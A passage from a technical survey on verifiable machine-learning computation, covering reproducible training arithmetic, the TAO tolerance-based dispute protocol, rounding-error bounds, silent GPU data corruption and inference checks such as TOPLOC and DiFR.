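((G1 + G2) + (G3 + G4)) + (G5 + G6)
```

The order of the training data also doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so anyone can replay a step on one device by doing each GPU's work in turn and adding the gradients in the same order. The device can be an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so replaying it on a single H100 would take roughly 20 minutes.

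In a refereed dispute, this would allow a party with much less hardware than the trainer to check any one step. It would still need a cluster to repeat the whole run, and the run is expensive:

| GPUs | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 tokens/s | 23,600 tokens/s | 42,100 tokens/s |
| 48 | 1,136,000 tokens/s | 129,100 tokens/s | 217,500 tokens/s |

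On eight GPUs, 16-bit RepOps is about 12 times slower than PyTorch, a much larger gap than the 67% that Arun and colleagues measured for Llama-1B. The GPU's matrix units probably explain the difference. PyTorch uses them for 16-bit numbers, but RepOps can't because it can't control the order in which they add. The order doesn't matter for 8-bit whole numbers, so RepOps can use the matrix units too, and the gap shrinks to between 5.2 and 6.8 times.

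Hashing the state after every step takes another six seconds. Donaghy and colleagues expect to nearly eliminate this time by hashing on the GPU. With hashing included, the 48-GPU run was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Two parties together would therefore need about 13 times the computing time of one ordinary run, more than the limit of ten times that Arun and colleagues gave in 2025.

### Exact sums in four bits

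Fixing the order of additions may not be enough to make runs identical when numbers have fewer than 16 bits. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) studies training in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that both AMD and Nvidia support. The format's specification leaves the rounding of intermediate sums to the manufacturer, so two chips can add the same numbers in the same order and still get different bits. MXFP4 also makes a model more sensitive to such differences. When Rhyner and colleagues split Qwen3-8B across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many output tokens changed with MXFP4 as with 16-bit numbers.

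Their solution, CertiSum, relies on these numbers having few digits. An MXFP4 number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, positive or negative, multiplied by a power of two that 32 neighboring numbers share. If all these powers equal 1, every number is a whole number of halves, at most 12, and the product of two numbers is a whole number of quarters, at most 144. The GPU adds the products as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent every whole number of quarters up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. It can therefore add as many as 116,508 products without rounding, so the result is the same in any order and on either manufacturer's chip.

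When the shared powers differ, fewer products fit. CertiSum quickly computes an upper bound on each sum and accepts the GPU's result if the bound is below 2²⁴ units. Otherwise, it recomputes the sum with slower, exact arithmetic. In training on educational web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no more than 24 bits. But CertiSum uses exact arithmetic from the start for attention and nearly all weight gradient calculations, because the quick test would rarely succeed there.

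An AMD MI350X and an Nvidia GB200 produced identical weights at every step of a 200-step training run of Qwen3-8B. On the AMD chip, training with CertiSum took 11.8% to 60.5% longer for larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer for smaller ones, than the same 4-bit training without exact sums.

For resolving a dispute, exact sums are better than a fixed order of addition because the parties only have to agree on the numbers being added. They can use chips from different manufacturers and divide the work as they like, and the referee can add in whatever order suits its hardware. The chips still have to return the exact sum whenever it fits in 24 bits, and the model has to work when trained with 4-bit numbers.

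## Resolving disputes when honest runs differ slightly

Requiring all honest runs to give identical bits slows the parties down or restricts their choice of hardware and number format. TAO, the protocol by Yao and colleagues, instead accepts any result within a set tolerance. The parties can keep using the chip makers' ordinary kernels, but the usual search for the disputed step no longer works.

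### Why "close enough" breaks bisection

Bisection compares hashes, so a harmless rounding difference can end the search before it reaches a step where one party cheated. Someone has to compare the numbers behind the hashes to find the cheating.

Closeness also isn't transitive. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and three parties report 10.0, 10.8 and 11.6. The party with 10.8 agrees with both of the others, but they don't agree with each other. The referee therefore can't follow Verde in sorting the parties into groups that made the same claim.

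The proof that an honest party always wins also fails. In ordinary bisection, both parties begin the last step from exactly the same state, so if their results differ, at most one can be right. If their states are only close, both can run the step correctly and still disagree. For example, a step might compute 1,000 × (*x* − 10), with a tolerance of 0.01. If one party has *x* = 10.001 and the other has *x* = 10.003, their states count as agreeing, but their results are 1 and 3, which differ by more than the tolerance.

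Two honest challengers may also accuse different parts of the same computation. Suppose a provider cheats in part 2, and the tolerance is again 1:

| Where they compare | Difference from challenger A | Difference from challenger B |
|---|---|---|
| End of part 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| End of part 2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

A accuses part 2. B accuses part 1, which the provider ran correctly, and may lose the dispute.

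TAO handles the mismatched inputs by making the challenger accept the provider's exact inputs to whichever part the challenger disputes. To choose the part, it uses thresholds that everyone knows in advance. These thresholds make borderline cases rarer but can't eliminate them, because two challengers with different GPUs still measure slightly different distances.

### What the parties commit to

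The model's owner publishes Merkle roots for the weights and for the computational graph. Each item in the weight tree covers one tensor's values, number format and shape. Each item in the graph tree covers one operator's type, settings and inputs. The owner also publishes the thresholds, so nobody can change them during a dispute.

The provider, which Yao and colleagues call the proposer, runs the model and posts a single hash covering both roots, the input, the output, and details such as the GPU type, the kernel versions and the length of the challenge window. During that window, anyone who has the weights can rerun the model and open a dispute if the output differs by more than the thresholds allow. In the prototype, the referee was a contract on an Ethereum test network, but a trusted server could do the same job.

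### How calibration sets the thresholds

Yao and colleagues measured how much honest runs differ by running each model on each of 50 inputs on four types of GPU: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. Comparing all six pairs of GPUs on every input gave 300 comparisons for each operator. Each comparison gave one difference for each number in the operator's output.

A longer prompt produces bigger tensors and makes that list longer, so TAO can't set a separate limit for each position in a tensor. Instead, it sorts the differences by size and records the 1st, 5th, 10th and further percentiles, up to the largest difference. For each percentile, it takes the highest value from all 300 comparisons and multiplies it by three. It does this for absolute differences and for differences relative to the size of the number.

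Here is a made-up example, in millionths:

| Percentile | Highest value in calibration | Threshold | Value in the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 99th | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 100th (largest difference) | 20 | 60 | 30 |

The disputed tensor fails because its median difference is 8 millionths, and the limit for the median is 3 millionths. A single limit of 60 millionths for every number would have let it pass. The median limit stops a cheater from altering every number by the largest amount that calibration found in any one of them.

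With only fifty calibration inputs, a new input that resembles them has up to a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding the calibrated maximum for a given operator and percentile. A model with thousands of operators would often exceed at least one maximum, so the extra factor of three is essential. Yao and colleagues tested whether their measurements were stable, and found that for nine in ten operators, leaving out any one input changed the typical value by at most 2%. But this test used medians, while the thresholds use maximums, which one unusual input can raise considerably.

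### Narrowing the dispute to one operator

In each round, the proposer splits the disputed part of the graph into *N* consecutive slices. For each slice, it posts hashes of the tensors that enter and leave, with membership proofs that the operators and weights belong to the committed model. The challenger recomputes the slices and picks the first one whose output differs from the proposer's by more than a threshold. It thereby accepts all the earlier slices, and with them the exact inputs to the one it picked. The next round splits that slice, and the rounds continue until a single operator is left.

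The test models have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. Splitting the disputed operators in two each round takes 11 to 13 rounds. On BERT-large, a language model that classifies text, splitting them into 12 slices reduces this to about three rounds. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices, because more slices barely shorten the dispute and make the proofs larger.

Accepting the earlier slices could be a problem if small deviations grew as they passed through the network. The average difference between GPUs stayed roughly level from the first operators to the last, apart from isolated spikes. This suggests that ordinary rounding errors don't build up much, but a cheater could choose deviations that reinforce each other.

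Once the dispute has narrowed to a single operator, there are two ways to settle it. If any number in the proposer's output differs from a reference calculation by more than rounding could explain, the challenger demands a proof that the output is within the rounding bound. The proposer can't provide one, so it loses. If the output is within that bound but outside the calibrated thresholds, a committee decides. Each member runs the operator on the agreed inputs, compares the result with the proposer's, and votes.

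### Deriving the rounding bounds

A floating-point addition returns the exact sum multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is a small rounding error. Its size is at most *u*, the *unit roundoff*, which is 2⁻²⁴ or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. Adding three numbers from left to right gives

```
((x1 + x2)(1 + δ2) + x3)(1 + δ3)
   = x1(1 + δ2)(1 + δ3) + x2(1 + δ2)(1 + δ3) + x3(1 + δ3)
```

A sum of *n* terms takes *n* − 1 additions, so each term picks up at most *n* − 1 of these factors. The product of *m* factors is at most (1 + *u*)^*m*, which is no more than 1/(1 − *mu*) as long as *mu* is below 1. The product therefore differs from 1 by at most *mu*/(1 − *mu*). Setting *m* = *n* − 1 and adding up the terms gives the worst-case bound:

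```
|computed − exact| ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) · (|x1| + ... + |xn|)
```

For 4,096 terms, the error is at most 0.00024 times the sum of the absolute values, whatever the order of addition.

To reach this limit, every rounding would have to be as large as possible and push the result in the same direction. In practice, some go up and others go down. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, therefore treat the rounding errors as independent random numbers with an average of zero. The logarithm of a product of *m* factors is then a sum of *m* independent numbers, each about as large as *u* at most. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that such a sum strays from its average by more than about λ√*m* · *u* with a probability of at most 2e^(−λ²/2). Undoing the logarithm shows that the product differs from 1 by at most

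```
exp(λ√m · u + m·u² / (1 − u)) − 1   ≈   λ√m · u
```

With λ = 4, this holds at least 99.93% of the time. The error in a sum of *n* terms is then at most about 4*u*√*n* times the sum of their absolute values. For 4,096 terms, the factor 4*u*√*n* is 0.000015, one-sixteenth of the worst case. TAO uses this *probabilistic bound* for its leaf check.

Both bounds are loose for real networks. They depend on the sum of the absolute values, so a sum whose positive and negative terms nearly cancel gets the same allowance as if all its terms were positive. They also have to cover every order of addition. If a GPU adds the terms in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, the worst-case error grows only with log₂ *n*, as *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited-Precision Stochastic Rounding* (2026) notes. With 4,096 terms, each term goes through 12 roundings instead of up to 4,095.

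Many operators do more than add. Softmax, for example, subtracts the largest input from all the others, takes exponentials, adds them up and divides. TAO works out how each step passes on the error from the steps before it, then adds the step's own rounding error. It doesn't carry the error into the next operator, because the bound for a deep network would then be too large to be useful.

### When the probabilistic bound fails

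The 99.93% figure applies to the factors attached to one term. To cover all *n* terms, Higham and Mary multiply the chance of failure by *n*, which leaves no guarantee for 4,096 terms with λ = 4. Other analyses, such as *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021), bound the error of the total directly. But an operator can output a million sums, and TAO's leaf check rejects the output if even one sum is outside its bound. With a 0.07% chance of failure for each sum, about 670 honest values could be outside their bounds.

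Errors are usually much smaller than this suggests. In 5,000 test runs with random numbers between 0 and 1, Higham and Mary found only one error that exceeded the bound with λ = 1. A referee can also guard against the problem by dividing a fixed chance of failure among all the outputs, as Shi (2026) does in *Beyond atol and rtol* to test GPU kernels for bugs. For a million outputs and a total chance of one in a million, λ rises from 4 to about 7.7, so the tolerance is less than twice as wide.

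Raising λ doesn't help when rounding errors aren't independent or don't average zero. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) acknowledges an old objection that they don't behave like random variables at all. Higham and Mary give two examples:

- If all the terms are equal, many successive additions make the same error, and the errors accumulate.
- In a very long sum of positive terms, the total becomes so large that further terms round away to nothing. With 32-bit numbers, this begins to matter at about a million terms. With 16-bit numbers, it takes only about 10,000.

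Shi gives a case where 4,096 identical products have a total error of exactly 8, while a model that assumes independent errors predicts at most 1.42. Shi also found that the matrix units of two Nvidia GPUs are biased toward zero, and uses a worst-case bound for them. TAO assumes standard rounding, and Yao and colleagues turned off a reduced-precision mode of the matrix units for their experiments.

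### Results on four models

Yao and colleagues tested TAO on the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the two language models, the calibrated thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds. In Qwen3-8B, typical differences between GPUs ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, while the bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². For ResNet-152, the differences and the bounds were both around 10⁻⁵.

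They also tested whether a cheating proposer could change a model's answer without exceeding the tolerance. Each attempt aimed at a particular wrong answer, and the targets ranged from fairly likely to very unlikely ones. The table gives the success rates across these groups of targets:

| Model | Calibrated thresholds | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
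| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

These results explain why TAO needs the committee. The bounds can catch a provider that swaps in a smaller model, because its output is usually far outside them, but a careful attacker can still alter the output to some extent while staying within them. The calibrated thresholds stopped all 1,250 attempts, even when Yao and colleagues loosened them threefold. A different attack might still succeed.

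In a dispute with two-way splits, the challenger does between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one run of the model, in addition to the run that revealed the discrepancy. The range is wide because some operators need much more computation than others. The referee's contract used about 2 million gas per dispute, compared with roughly 226,000 for posting a result that nobody disputes.

TAO added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B on 100 text samples when there was no dispute. The extra time comes from the software settings that make each GPU more predictable. Both versions in the comparison used 32-bit numbers, so the figure doesn't include the slowdown from giving up faster 16-bit arithmetic.

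TAO raised no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a provider that answers a million requests a day would face about 3,000 false disputes a day if challengers checked every request.

### Trusting a committee

Refereed delegation normally needs only one honest party. TAO keeps this property for deviations that exceed the theoretical bound. For smaller deviations, most of the committee must be honest. If 30% of the available members are dishonest, a randomly chosen committee of five has a dishonest majority 16% of the time. With 21 members, the chance falls to 2.6%. An adversary that can register many accounts could raise its share well above 30%.

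Yao and colleagues assume that most committee members are honest, although they describe the committee as small. Their payment scheme may also bias members toward guilty verdicts. In random audits, members split part of the penalty if they find the proposer guilty and receive a fee from users if they don't, so they earn more by convicting when their share is larger than the fee.

*EigenAI* also uses a committee, even though its runs are reproducible bit for bit. Each member votes on whether its own output exactly matches the disputed one. A verdict typically requires two-thirds of the votes, weighted by the money each member has deposited. Honest members with the specified hardware and software should vote the same way, whereas in TAO, honest members with different GPUs can disagree if the proposer's output is close to a threshold.

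### New hardware and lower precision

A new GPU or software update may change rounding enough for an honest run to exceed the old thresholds. Yao and colleagues suggest listing the approved configurations and calibrating thresholds for each. If an honest provider with a new configuration triggers a dispute, the committee can clear the provider, and the owner can then update the thresholds.

Whoever sets the thresholds has to choose which hardware and software to count as honest, and covering more hardware makes the test less sensitive. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *DiFR* when checking text from language models. They could detect small changes to how Qwen3-30B-A3B chose its tokens if the provider and the checker had the same type of GPU. When they also counted a second type as honest, their standard score no longer caught the smallest changes. One popular software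 package differed from the others about as much as a deliberate reduction in precision did, so they left it out of their main set of honest configurations.

How much honest runs differ also depends on the input. For one operator, Shi found that correct implementations needed a tolerance 20 times wider on some kinds of input than on others. Thresholds from 50 typical inputs could therefore be too strict for an unusual one. Shi instead calculates the tolerance from the actual input, using a refined version of the probabilistic bound. On one GPU, this caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four sets of fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in the main tests, which had 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs. Shi's method works with 16-bit numbers, but nobody appears to have tried it as a leaf check in a dispute.

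Yao and colleagues tested TAO only with 32-bit numbers, but providers commonly run language models with 16-bit numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured how much a model's internal numbers change with batch size. The changes were 8,192 times larger in the 16-bit format FP16 than with 32-bit numbers, and eight times larger again in BF16, which keeps fewer significant digits. TAO could calibrate thresholds for these formats, but the thresholds would have to be much wider, and the success rates in the attack tests might not hold.

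### Near-ties between tokens

A language model scores every possible next token, and when the top two scores are almost equal, small differences between runs can change which token ranks first. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports the gap between the top two scores for 2.6 million tokens from three models. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so a gap of 0.1 means the top token is about 10% more likely than the runner-up. The typical gap was between 4 and 19, but about 1% of gaps were under 0.1 and one in 10,000 was under 0.001.

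With BF16, changing the GPU typically moved the gap by 0.063, so 31% to 100% of test problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and test. With 32-bit arithmetic, the gap typically moved by less than 0.00004, and at most 0.51% of problems diverged. Small gaps are spread roughly evenly, so ten times less rounding error means about ten times fewer changed tokens. Some tokens can still change at any level of precision unless the computation is exactly reproducible.

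Near-ties also limit what the attack tests show. In the tests on Qwen3-8B, the wrong answers trailed by about 18 points on average, even in the closest group. Under the calibrated thresholds, failed attempts still narrowed the gap by about 0.8, which would be more than enough to change the token in a near-tie. A reply of 500 tokens might have five gaps under 0.1, so a proposer could have some influence over the text without exceeding any threshold.

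Yao and colleagues propose agreeing on a tie-break rule in advance so that honest parties choose the same token. For example, if the top two scores are within 0.05 of each other, the model could always choose the token with the lower number in its vocabulary. This works well when both parties see a gap of about 0.001. But if one sees 0.0499 and the other 0.0501, only the first applies the rule, and half the time they choose different tokens. Since gaps around 0.05 are about as common as gaps around zero, honest parties would disagree about as often as before.

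When honest runs differ slightly, a referee can accept either answer near a rounding boundary. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) does this when checking a database of numerical codes for texts. If the verifier's own value is so close to a boundary that an honest party could have rounded the other way, the verifier marks the code as ambiguous.

Karvonen and colleagues use a score instead of a yes-or-no test. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, so the checker knows which token it would have chosen. If the provider chose another, the score is how far that token trailed the checker's choice. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, and a near-tie adds almost nothing to the score. Averaging the score over 300 tokens was enough to detect a model whose weights had been reduced to four bits. A high average is good evidence that a provider is running the wrong model, but it can't settle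 a dispute over one token.

The parties could also use reproducible arithmetic only where small numerical differences could change the result. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a system that generates text with fast BF16 kernels and rechecks a token with a deterministic method when the top two scores are close. The system rechecked 18.56% of steps on Llama-3.1-8B and 15.05% on Qwen2.5-14B, and made the text independent of batch size. To resolve a dispute between parties using different types of GPU, the deterministic method would have to give the same bits on all of them.

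Training a model to leave larger gaps helps only a little. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, this training reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy on math problems by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

### Penalties when the test can be wrong

With exact reproducibility, a penalty deters cheating if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of detection. A test with a tolerance can miss fraud or convict an honest provider, so Yao and colleagues add two error rates. Let ε₁ be the share of checked frauds that the test misses and ε₂ the chance that an honest provider loses its deposit. If someone checks a fraction *q* of jobs, the penalty *S* has to satisfy

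```
S > (savings from cheating) / (q(1 − ε1) − ε2)
```

Suppose cheating saves $10, challengers and auditors check 1% of jobs, and the test misses 0.1% of frauds. Without false convictions, the penalty must be more than about $1,001 to deter cheating. If the false conviction rate ε₂ is 0.3%, the highest rate consistent with the 1,000 honest runs, the penalty must be more than $1,431. An honest provider would then lose about $4.29 per job on average and have to raise its price to cover the loss. If ε₂ were 1%, no penalty would deter cheating, because honest providers would lose their deposits as often as cheaters.

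The formula applies ε₂ to every job, including those that nobody checks. If only checked jobs can lead to a false conviction, the minimum penalty in the example falls to about $1,004 and the average loss to 3 cents per job. The formula's higher figures are more realistic if challengers can tell which honest results the test would wrongly reject and dispute only those.

The formula covers a provider that cheats to save money, for instance by running a smaller model. A provider might instead try to alter a particular answer while staying within the tolerance. Yao and colleagues argue that this would cost far more than the fee for the job, but they count only the fee as the provider's income. An altered answer could be worth much more than the fee if it directs an advertisement or a payment in the provider's favor, and a penalty can't deter a change that the test doesn't detect.

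## Deciding whether a mismatch is rounding, fault or deviation

A dispute over a neural network ends at one operator, where both parties accept the inputs but report different outputs. The referee can usually tell which output to reject, but not why it was wrong. The reason matters to a client deciding whether to hire that party again, and to anyone who has to fix the problem.

### Possible causes and the tests that separate them

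| Cause | What it looks like at the operator | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Different order of additions | Many values differ in their last digits, some up and some down | Compare with the rounding bound |
| Undeclared change of precision or kernel | Nearly all values differ, by an amount typical of the number format | Inspect the agreed configuration, then rerun with the suspected format |
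| Different random seed | Values look normal but don't match, starting at the first operator that draws random numbers | Rerun with the agreed seed |
| Ambiguous specification | Each party's output repeats exactly with its own software | Read the specification, since no rerun can decide |
| Software bug | Usually the same error on every device with the same software and input | Rerun on another device, then with other software |
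| Hardware fault | Often a few wrong values, sometimes by a large factor, and not on every run | Rerun on a healthy device, then look for recurrence on the original one |
| Deliberate alteration | Can look like any of the others | None on its own |

Errors from lower precision and most bugs repeat exactly on the same device, so a rerun there cannot rule them out if the error persists. If the error disappears, the likely cause is a hardware fault or a party that altered its first answer. A rerun on a different type of device may change the order of additions, so it isolates a hardware fault only if healthy devices of both types give identical bits.

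*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, does this for its own training runs. ByteDance fixes the order of every sum and message, replays the suspicious steps on both the suspected GPUs and healthy ones, and looks for the first tensor that differs. Because the order is fixed, any difference points to hardware. ByteDance has resolved 40 incidents this way. Fixing the order changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%, far less than the slowdowns reported for RepOps, but ByteDance doesn't need identical results from different types of GPU.

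The agreed configuration determines what counts as a deviation. In TAO, the provider posts its configuration with each result and may reorder sums and merge kernels freely. Using approximate "fast math" or lower precision, such as 8-bit arithmetic, is a violation unless the provider has declared it. The configuration is only the provider's own claim, but the referee can test part of it. If the provider named an Nvidia GPU that *Hawkeye* covers, the referee can reproduce that GPU's rounding, and an exact match rules out both a fault and tampering at that operator.

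Sometimes the agreement doesn't settle whether a mismatch is rounding, a fault or a deviation. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that users have to decide which differences between software packages to accept. A referee can't make that decision after the fact without penalizing a party for breaking a rule that nobody had written down.

Bugs and hardware faults are also easy to confuse. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in ByteDance's training software that made a kernel write outside its own memory, which set off an alarm meant for hardware faults. Zheng, Wang and colleagues report a hardware fault that looked like a bug. A faulty GPU calculated a remainder incorrectly, and the program used the result to look up an entry that didn't exist and crashed at a correct line of code.

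### Three possible errors in one sum

Suppose the disputed operator adds 4,096 products in 32-bit arithmetic. Relative to the sum of the terms' absolute values, the worst-case bound is then 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the probabilistic bound 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The referee recomputes the sum in 64-bit arithmetic and compares a party's output with it:

| Error, relative to the sum of absolute values | Compared with the bounds | What the referee can conclude |
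|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | About 150 times smaller than the probabilistic bound | Ordinary rounding explains it |
| 10⁻⁴ | Over six times the probabilistic bound, but under half the worst-case bound | Rounding is possible but unlikely |
| 10⁻² | About 40 times the worst-case bound | 32-bit rounding can't explain it |

The referee needs the 64-bit reference because two honest parties may round in opposite directions, so their outputs can differ by twice the error bound for either one. The referee also has to divide the error by the sum of the terms' absolute values rather than by the result. If the terms nearly cancel and the result is only a thousandth of that sum, an error of 10⁻⁷ relative to the sum is 10⁻⁴ relative to the result, which makes an honest party look suspicious.

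An error of 10⁻⁷ doesn't prove that the party was honest. The party could have changed the last digits on purpose, which is harmless in most places but could change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

The error of 10⁻⁴ is the hardest to classify. If rounding errors were independent, the chance of an error this large would be about 1 in 10¹⁴⁹, so either the assumption is wrong or something other than rounding happened. The referee has the inputs and can check for the known exceptions, such as a sum of equal terms. It should also consider an undeclared switch to 16-bit inputs. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding both factors can change a product by up to about 0.8%. Over 4,096 products these changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of around 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the sum. FP16 keeps three more binary digits, which reduces the typical error to about 7 × 10⁻⁶, within the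 probabilistic bound.

Yao and colleagues expect undeclared reductions in precision to cause errors far outside the theoretical bounds. That is realistic for 4-bit weights, but these estimates suggest that a switch to FP16 may not be detectable from a single sum. The whole output tensor is more informative because it may contain a million such sums. The switch would shift nearly all of them by much more than 32-bit rounding usually does, and would push some past the bound.

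An error of 10⁻² leaves a coarser number format, a bug, a hardware fault or tampering. Its size alone can't separate them.

### How often hardware corrupts a result

*Silent data corruption* means that hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. It is rare on any one chip but common in large training runs. According to 2024 figures cited in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's fleet causes such errors, across several generations and manufacturers.

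Lei and colleagues provide the most detailed count. They monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. As ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

This is an average of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours:

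| Job | GPU-hours | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU for a week | 168 | 0.00009 | 1 in 11,600 |
| 100 GPUs for a week | 16,800 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 GPUs for 30 days | 7.2 million | 3.7 | 98% |

A party with no faulty GPUs does better than this average, and a party with one does much worse.

These figures weaken the assumption that at least one party is honest, because a well-meaning party with a faulty GPU hasn't run the program correctly. If two parties each trained on 10,000 GPUs for 30 days without checking for faults, the chance that both runs contained an error would be about 95%, and the referee would then have to accept a faulty run.

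Parties on this scale therefore have to find faults before they commit to a result. Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, first runs checks that need little compute during training. One uses the fact that the row sums of a matrix product A × B must equal A times the row sums of B. Training software also computes some values twice to save memory, and AEGIS compares the two copies. It rechecks suspicious matrix products by repeating part of the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%, and other checks found only one faulty GPU that it had missed. At that rate, a 30-day run on 10,000 GPUs would have roughly a one-in-five chance of an undetected error, although this estimate is based on a single missed fault.

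Looking for unusual numbers is less reliable than repeating the work. *TrainSDC* (2026) checks one part of the attention calculation and also tests for unusual values. It caught 71% of the faults its developers injected into one small language model and 63% in another, but just over 40% of faults that changed only ten values. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) suggests repeating the latest training step after an alarm, so a false alarm adds only one step.

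### What a hardware fault looks like

Ma and colleagues paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one. They gave both machines the same inputs and corrected the faulty machine's values after each part of the network so that errors couldn't build up. The healthy machines always agreed exactly. Three faulty machines made no errors in this test. On most of the others, fewer than one value in 10,000 was wrong in the forward attention calculation, but on the worst machine 2.9% were wrong. The errors came in bursts, and a few were enormous. At one point, the wrong values on one machine were off by more than 1,000 times the correct value on average.

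The positions of the errors can also identify a fault. In one case Lei and colleagues investigated, a GPU produced a 768 × 2,048 matrix in which the wrong values mostly came in groups of four, at regular intervals in both directions. They traced the errors to the matrix hardware in one of the GPU's execution units. The same unit gave correct results when it used its ordinary arithmetic hardware. Rounding wouldn't produce such a pattern, and a cheater would have little reason to create one.

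Other faults are much harder to recognize. Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found one whose average error was less than 0.001. Some GPUs failed only with certain kernels, number formats or ranges of input values. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts looked normal. Searching for infinities and invalid numbers wouldn't help much either, since they made up only 1% of 600 million corrupted values in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

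The best evidence for a hardware fault is that the error recurs on the same GPU. Every fault that Lei and colleagues confirmed did so, after anywhere from seconds to days. But a clean rerun doesn't rule out a fault. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, ten reruns would all come out clean 82% of the time, and you would need about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing the error again. On the 23 GPUs that Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from all of them to one in 100 million.

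Standard diagnostic tests can miss hardware faults. The GPU maker's tests caught only two of eight faulty machines that AEGIS had identified. Another faulty GPU passed every test after a reboot, then failed again a month later. A party that blames its hardware may therefore be telling the truth even if its GPU passes the tests.

A long record of each device's errors is more useful than one inspection. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a prototype that logs the GPU, layer, position and size of every error, so that an operator can remove a GPU that fails more often than the rest of the fleet. The prototype works with whole numbers, so it needs no tolerance for rounding. Meta (2025) reports that its monitor, which looks for anomalies tied to a particular processor core, outperforms testing by 41%. In a dispute, though, such records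 belong to the accused party, which could have edited them.

### Checks that pool many outputs

Another approach is to collect evidence from many outputs without looking for a faulty operator. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a check for language models. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, which the model uses to calculate token scores. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones, which can vanish when positive and negative terms cancel.

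The provider saves space by encoding the values and their positions in a polynomial that gives the right value at each of the 128 positions, using whole-number arithmetic modulo a suitable number. It sends only the coefficients, and the proof takes 258 bytes. The verifier processes the finished text in one pass, finds its own 128 largest values, and compares them with the polynomial's values at those positions. In the 16-bit tests, the provider failed if more than 38 exponents differed, or if the significant digits differed too much where the exponents matched.

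| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The agreed model on various GPUs and attention kernels | At most 28 |
| The agreed model with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues found no false positives or false negatives in tests that changed the model, the prompt or the precision (from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers). But they chose the thresholds after studying the errors in the same kind of data, and they expect small changes to a prompt or to the weights to be much harder to detect. In preliminary tests, 8-bit inference differed only slightly from 16-bit. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold doesn't detect reduced precision reliably. A dishonest customer might also search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, to make an honest provider fail the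 check.

TOPLOC doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write the reply with a cheap model, run the agreed model once over the finished text, and send a valid proof. DiFR closes this gap, because it compares each token with the verifier's own choice under a shared random seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested nine configurations of each of three models, with about a million tokens per configuration. The number of tokens needed to detect a deviation depended on its size:

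| Deviation | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | About 300 |
| Stored attention values reduced to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature (the randomness of token choice) of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, but unreliable for one model when honest providers used different GPUs |

DiFR needs this many because even a wrongly configured model often picks the same token as the correct one more than 95% of the time. A second version of DiFR compares compressed internal values instead of tokens and detects 4-bit weights from two tokens. Like TOPLOC, this version can't show that the provider chose the tokens properly.

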